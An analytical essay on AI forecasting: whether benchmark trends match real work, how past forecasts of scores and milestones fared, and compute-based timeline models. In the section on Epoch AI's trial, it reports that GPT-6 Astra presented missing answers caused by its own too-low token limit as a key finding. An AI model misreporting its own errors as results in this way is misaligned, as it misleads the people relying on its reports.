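The next year of ECI scores should help show whether the whole frontier is speeding up too. If the best score rises from Claude Fable 5's by 14 points a year, it would reach about 176 by June 2027. At Anthropic's recent pace, it would reach about 185. That gap is about three times the typical margin of error on a single score.

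## Do benchmark trends carry over to real work?

A benchmark task usually comes with everything needed to solve it, and a program scores the result. Real work often depends on earlier decisions, colleagues' preferences and undocumented code, and only another person can judge whether the result is good. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that researchers often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to match human standards, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests.

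Even if models do worse at work than on tests, benchmark trends can still be useful for forecasting. Suppose a model's time horizon at work is always 1/*k* of its horizon on a benchmark, and both double every *d* months. Work then lags the benchmark by

*d* × log₂ *k* months

If the time horizons on benchmarks and at work both double every 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling time, a tenfold gap between them is a delay of 12 months, and a forecaster can correct for it by adding a year. But if the horizon at work doubles only every seven months, the gap grows to more than ninetyfold after two years, and no fixed delay will correct the forecast.

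### Code that passes tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source software projects. An AI agent solves an issue if its code change passes a set of tests. To see whether the projects would accept such changes, METR (2026) paid four active maintainers to review 296 of them without knowing who or what wrote each one. The changes covered 95 issues in three projects and came from five models, the oldest from June 2024 and the newest from September 2025.

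The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted 68%. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

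Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others were just badly written. A human contributor could have revised the code after a review, but the agents had only one attempt, so METR doesn't conclude that they couldn't write acceptable code. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one specific change, so other valid solutions may fail. METR checked 27 issues for this problem and found it in only one.

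The evidence that acceptance rates grew more slowly than test scores is much weaker. Test scores on the 95 issues rose by about 28 points a year, and adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

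A gap in percentage points can also widen when the delay is constant. If two S-shaped curves differ only by a fixed delay, the gap between them grows while the first curve climbs and closes after that curve levels off. If scores rise 28 points a year, a 24-point gap is a delay of about ten months.

Trials that compare developers working with and without AI measure usefulness more directly. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. METR started another in August 2025 with newer tools, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps, so the two trials can't establish a trend (METR, 2026).

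### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score was the percentage of items it met on a rubric of what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. Epoch AI would be willing to hand over a task to a model that scored 100% on it. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

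Some of the failures were errors of judgment that an automatic test might not catch. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard on any task in November either, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on ECI.

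Two models can have the same ECI score even when one is better at math and the other at programming. Lee found such a split in the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on math benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The ranking also depends on which work the test covers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they considered it bad at software engineering.

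Steady progress on a rubric could lead to a late, rapid rise in the number of tasks that a company can hand over, so an average of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and the model meets each one independently. At 65% per item, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time, compared with 14% of the time at 82% per item and 60% at 95%. Real rubric items aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Epoch AI has already removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

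### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest claim that benchmark trends mislead. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates that the best model available on September 1 had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

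Naam took Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
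|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

These figures allow a rough check of Naam's claims. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives:

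| Horizon inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The October figure for 80% success is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. Over the same seven months, a horizon doubling every 3.6 months would have grown 3.8×. The gap therefore widened a lot at 80% success, as Naam argues, but only moderately at 50%, where the internal horizon doubled about every five months. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extrapolating to tasks much shorter than two hours.

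### Are the two horizons comparable?

Some of the 33-fold gap comes from differences in measurement. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's bands use estimates of human effort. If those estimates assume someone who already knows the project, the same task counts as shorter in OpenAI's measure, which lowers the horizon. A person may also step in because they changed their mind or want a different style, and OpenAI's measure would not count that task as completed without intervention.

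The mix of tasks changes too, because people delegate harder work as agents improve. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They found that the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of this change, but tasks of the same length may also have become harder. If OpenAI's researchers also began delegating harder work, the internal figures understate how much the models improved.

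An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the request lacks necessary information. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon used earlier to illustrate METR's curve and adds a share of tasks that always fail, whatever their length.

| Tasks that always fail | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 71 minutes |
| 10% | 8.3 hours | 22.5 minutes |
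| 15% | 6.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| 20% | 5.1 hours | 0 |

If 15% of tasks always failed, the 80% horizon would shrink tenfold, while the 50% horizon would shrink by less than half. Such failures could explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon barely grew even though success on long tasks improved considerably.

However, impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. For a three-hour task, the same curve predicts a success rate of about 70%, or 59% if 15% of tasks are impossible. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October. The curve resembles the results of Claude Opus 4.6, and better models were available by then. So agents probably perform worse on OpenAI's internal tasks than on METR's, but by much less than the factor of 33 suggests if it is read as a difference in ability.

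The benchmark side of the ratio is uncertain too. Naam's figures convert ECI scores into time horizons, and an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is far beyond what METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks can measure.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If that figure is accurate and the gap stays constant, forecasts for work like OpenAI's would be 18 months too early at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about three years too early at seven months. A few months of internal data are too little to tell whether the gap will keep widening, especially since the answer depends on the success rate.

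### Discoveries as an outside check

Counts of discoveries avoid some of these problems because nobody has to estimate how long the work would take a person. They also reflect what people and AI achieve together.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, looked at security, mathematics and algorithms. Reports of security vulnerabilities had risen sharply:

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
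|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8× |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8× |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5× |

It is harder to tell how much of this rise AI caused. AI received credit for finding 11% of the Firefox vulnerabilities and 1.3% of Microsoft's, though people may have used it without saying so. The growth in reports also overstates the growth in danger. METR found that more severe categories generally grew less. It also cites figures from the security company VulnCheck, which show that vulnerabilities known to have been exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026, while all reported vulnerabilities rose 45%. However, attackers may not have exploited the newest vulnerabilities yet.

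METR considered the evidence for mathematics weaker at the time. Monthly submissions in combinatorics had roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more important discoveries. AI had helped resolve three problems from the established lists that METR checked, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, to which Claude Fable helped find a counterexample. Problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were also solved faster in 2026, and solutions credited to AI surged, but METR could date the solutions only roughly. METR's data end in August, so its cautious assessment does not cover the major results that followed.

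Progress on math benchmarks has therefore carried over to mathematical research, at least in part. But an open problem resembles a test question in that its statement is usually self-contained and other mathematicians or a proof checker can verify the answer. This success is much weaker evidence about jobs that depend on context and taste.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven public series on algorithmic progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and a contest to train an image classifier quickly. These problems are self-contained and easy to score, but that alone doesn't guarantee that AI will speed up discovery. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping algorithmic improvements secret, in which case discovery may have accelerated without appearing in the public record. It also suggests that people may have spent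 much more on finding vulnerabilities. If so, a forecast of discoveries has to include how much people will spend looking for them, which benchmark scores don't measure.

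## How accurate were forecasts of scores and milestones?

People have also forecast AI progress directly, by naming a score models would reach or a year when they would do something new. The dates in many of these forecasts have now passed.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a question with a closing date and a rule for settling it, such as "What will the best FrontierMath score be on December 31, 2025?" The forecaster gives a median, meaning they think the outcome is equally likely to be higher or lower, and usually an interval. About eight in ten outcomes should fall inside 80% intervals.

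A forecaster is biased if most outcomes fall on the same side of the median, and overconfident if too many fall outside the intervals. If someone answers ten questions with 80% intervals, and all ten outcomes are above the medians but eight are inside the intervals, the forecaster is biased but not overconfident. If five outcomes are above the medians and five below, but only four are inside the intervals, the forecaster is overconfident but not biased. One question isn't enough to distinguish either fault from bad luck.

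The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, while a forecast of 2% scores 0.96 if it does.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In June 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their median dates with what had happened. Six milestones had come earlier than forecast and six later. The researchers had correctly expected the history essay in 2023.

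Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts looked much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had been reached by June 2023, all before their new median dates. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

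The nine-to-zero count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. All the 2022 median dates were in 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be late in June 2023. The low probabilities that respondents had given to such early dates are stronger evidence.

Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten for a task of medium difficulty, whatever the current year is. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone's expected date moved three years later between them. It would have moved six years later if respondents had given the same number of years each time.

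The 2016 forecasts also look less balanced now than in 2023. Their median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, while the median in the 2022 survey was 2037. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. The median date for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. People who named a year for a given probability expected human-level AI in 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34. Respondents with a settled view would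 have given similar answers to both versions.

The median forecast for when AI could do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

The next survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that the respondents' median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. The solution took days and millions of dollars in computing power (AFP's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days* (2026)).

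### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 13%, but the best model scored 50%, far above the top of the forecast range. The forecasters had not expected models to reach 50% until 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57%, and the best score was nearly 68%. They were too optimistic about a third test, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attacks.

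The blog Planned Obsolescence reached a similar verdict about experts in general, most of whom were surprised by language models in 2022 and 2023.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to make predictions and try to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record on earlier questions, usually about politics and world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

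| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models produced all four of these outcomes, so the forecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

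The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. So a general habit of expecting slow technological change can't explain why they underestimated AI. Over all 38 questions settled so far, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

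### The later expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

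That forecast was five years too slow, but the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. The experts' 14% therefore meant about two problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

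The panel's numbers closely match METR's old trend. A 1.5-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every 4.3 months, the rate METR had published in January for models since 2023, it reaches 5.8 hours. The experts were even more cautious about later years. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, while the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in September 2027.

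### The survey of forecasts for 2025

The best results came from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, which drew 421 participants around the end of 2024. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed the answers with the survey's organizers:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
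|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
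| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, forecasters' 80% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, which is almost ideal. The share for OSWorld may be slightly off because Epoch AI later raised that outcome from 66.3%. Five benchmarks are also a small sample, however many people answered, especially because their scores tend to rise together.

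Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons for the Cybench miss. Some participants stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extrapolate from existing benchmark trends. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking contests might attract scrutiny, but companies were less reluctant than these participants expected.

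The near-perfect FrontierMath median of 40% is partly luck, because it combines early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score already exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for a year later. Epoch AI found that the forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low and those made after it were about 10 points too high.

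Participants did worse on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the miss. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even with the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters answered three yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. OpenAI raised all three. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

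### Forecasts for 2026

In October 2026 Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, many of them made for the expert panel. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

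Todd gives two reasons for these personal misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that on a hard benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a low score may soon double it again.

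Todd did better on time horizons. The forecast of 6 hours at 80% success seemed on track in October. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 participants in the 2025 survey. On January 14, 2026, Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Cotra set the median slightly above the long-run trend in case the recent, faster pace continued. Within weeks, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

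The tasks METR was using at the time can't reliably measure horizons that long, so neither forecast can be scored on them. The new guess roughly matches the faster trend. If a 12-hour horizon in February doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 96 hours by the end of December.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders, by contrast, have often overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks public predictions, had graded five by September and counted four as misses. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth miss was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI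 would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

The site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so its success rate of one in five doesn't describe company leaders in general. It also grades predictions pass or fail, so a leader who expects something in six months fails if it takes a year, even though someone who expected it in ten years would be much further off. Todd measured the size of the errors and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months generally took 6 to 18 months.

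Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Detailed scenarios can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later revised this to about 75%.

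Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who collected forecasts about AI from the public, found that some people were too sure that progress would be fast and others were too sure that it would be slow. The median forecast of such a group can still be accurate, even if most of its members give intervals that are far too narrow.

### Do the questions favor one verdict?

Grading forecasts before their deadline makes forecasters look as if they underestimated progress. A record score never falls, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in July but can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd graded in October, when results had already passed several of the forecasts for December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue at leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high, was still open. Alexander's grading of the 2022 researcher survey had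 the same problem.

Choosing only settled questions can have a similar effect. Of 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy (2023) commissioned in 2019, 69 had been settled unambiguously by June 2023. Questions about when something will happen are settled sooner if it happens early, so the settled ones can over-represent early events.

Most of the benchmark questions concern math and programming, where capabilities have grown fastest. Forecasts about other subjects were more often too optimistic. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021 and to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. Neither had happened by June 2023. Participants in the 2025 survey greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

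The fairest evidence comes from questions graded on or after their closing dates. Steinhardt's MATH forecast and the 2022 tournament were graded this way, and both show large underestimates. In the 2025 survey, five of the seven medians in the table were too low, but two of those five were almost exact. So forecasters clearly underestimated language models' scores in 2022, but participants who followed AI closely were only slightly too low on benchmarks for 2025. The large misses on math in 2026 are also real, because once a score has passed a forecast, that forecast can't turn out to be right.

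### Forecasters against simple extrapolation

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This comparison covers all 38 settled questions, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for those questions but would have failed badly on MATH. Alexander cites a better result for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its combined predictions on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The advantage was 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 for questions on all subjects, though the AI questions may have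 been harder.

Forecasters who extrapolate also have to judge which trend will continue. When Cotra made the January forecast, the longest time horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's five hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months from that model's release, it would reach about 19 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 64 hours, well above Cotra's 80th percentile.

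On FrontierMath, even a sensible extrapolation would have been too low. The best score at the end of 2024 was 24% according to OpenAI, though Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%. A year later, the best score was 40.7%. An S-shaped curve through those points gives between 55% and 61% by September 2026, depending on the 2024 figure used. That is much closer than Todd's forecast of 32%, partly because the curve includes scores from after that forecast, but it is still more than 30 points below the actual score of 94%.

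## How have models that turn compute into timelines fared?

Timeline models try to calculate when AI will reach a major milestone from the causes of progress. They project an input, usually training compute, convert it into capability, and find the date when capability crosses a threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research. In the simplest version, the input starts at *C*₀, grows by a factor of *g* each year, and must reach *K*. The wait in years is

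log(*K* ÷ *C*₀) ÷ log *g*

A tenfold error in the threshold *K* moves the predicted date by two and a half years if *g*, the annual growth factor, is 2.5, but by only one year if *g* is 10. An error in *g* changes the whole predicted wait by a percentage rather than by a fixed number of years.

### Biological anchors

The most influential model of this kind is in Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could first afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

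The first step was to estimate how much compute that would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had built such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered several ways to count the computation behind it. Epoch AI summarizes the resulting "anchors":

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
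| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

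The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped, and it ranges from about a second to decades.

The other three steps project what developers can afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Combined with the anchors, these assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

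### Which inputs were wrong?

The model's projection of raw compute for 2025 was close. It projected a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But two errors partly canceled out, since Grok 4 cost about half as much as projected and got about two and a half times as much computation per dollar.

Scott Alexander reviewed the whole forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026 and concluded that algorithmic progress was the main error. Cotra had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while Alexander uses an actual rate of 200%, or 3× a year. With compute growing 3.6× a year, effective compute grew about 10.7× a year. Alexander compares this with an expected 3.6×, but Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5×,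 so the gap in long-run growth was even larger.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Cotra acknowledged that algorithmic progress had received the least research of the four main inputs.

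A simplified calculation shows how much each correction matters. It uses only the medium-horizon anchor, starts from 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the beginning of 2025, and includes algorithmic progress since 2020. It sets the spending ceiling at $220 billion in 2025, rising 3% a year, and leaves out Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress.

| Assumptions | Year the threshold is affordable |
|---|---|
| Cotra's, with algorithms halving the requirement every 2.5 years | 2044 |
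| Spending raised so that compute grows 3.6× a year until the ceiling | 2044 |
| Algorithms halving the requirement every 16 months | 2038 |
| Algorithms improving 3× a year | 2032 |
| Faster algorithms (3×) and faster spending | 2030 |

Faster spending alone makes no difference because it only reaches its ceiling sooner. In the first two rows, spending has hit the ceiling by 2044, and the developer is waiting for cheaper chips and better algorithms. When algorithms improve faster, the developer can reach the threshold before the ceiling limits spending, so faster spending saves two years.

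The last row agrees with a more complete calculation. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. John Crox ran it with Epoch AI's figures in 2025 and got 2030. Alexander notes that the 2030 result fits current opinion, but that agreement can't confirm it, since current opinion could be wrong too.

The correction to efficiency growth matters most, but it also relies on the least certain measurement. Published estimates range from under 2× to about 10× a year. At Patel and Han's 1.9× a year, with Cotra's other assumptions, the simplified calculation would give a date of 2036.

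The compute requirement is harder to check. If algorithms improved 3× a year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, ten times the lifetime anchor. AI has not yet had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, so that anchor was probably too low. Alexander also thinks the shortest horizon is ruled out because models already complete tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is about how much experience a model needs in training, so METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can finish, don't test it directly.

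### What the critics got right

Some early critics noticed that Cotra had put the most work into the compute requirement, which turned out to matter less. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent relatively little time on inputs other than the compute requirement, whose distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on only one or two parameters. That critique stressed the continuation of Moore's law, which was the wrong parameter to focus on, but it also questioned the estimate of algorithmic progress.

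Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it treated important rates as fixed numbers. Using ranges would have allowed for faster algorithmic progress, which would have made early dates more probable. The published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one Alexander considers the current median.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors entirely and expected AI sooner, partly because researchers might discover a new approach before brute force succeeded. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner, although progress has so far come mostly from scaling up the existing approach.

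A commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review suggested that social pressure might have determined Cotra's answer, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that Cotra had used essentially the only relevant study available. The commenter answered that there had still been room to adjust, since Cotra's 2022 revision, which moved the median to about 2040, changed several other assumptions. Neither argument can establish what influenced the original estimates.

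### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler version of the same method in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, estimates that training compute and better algorithms each add about 0.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. It also counts further gains from "unhobbling", which means giving models tools, longer reasoning and the ability to act as agents. Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute had grown about 100,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, expected a similar increase by the end of 2027, and concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by then.

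The largest known training run kept up with the compute trend. If compute had grown by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-4's release, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, somewhat less than the estimate for Grok 4. But many leading models used far less compute than that, and their developers relied more on what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling.

*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later essay in the series, projected the size of the largest training clusters:

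| Year | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 gigawatts | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | Over $1 trillion |

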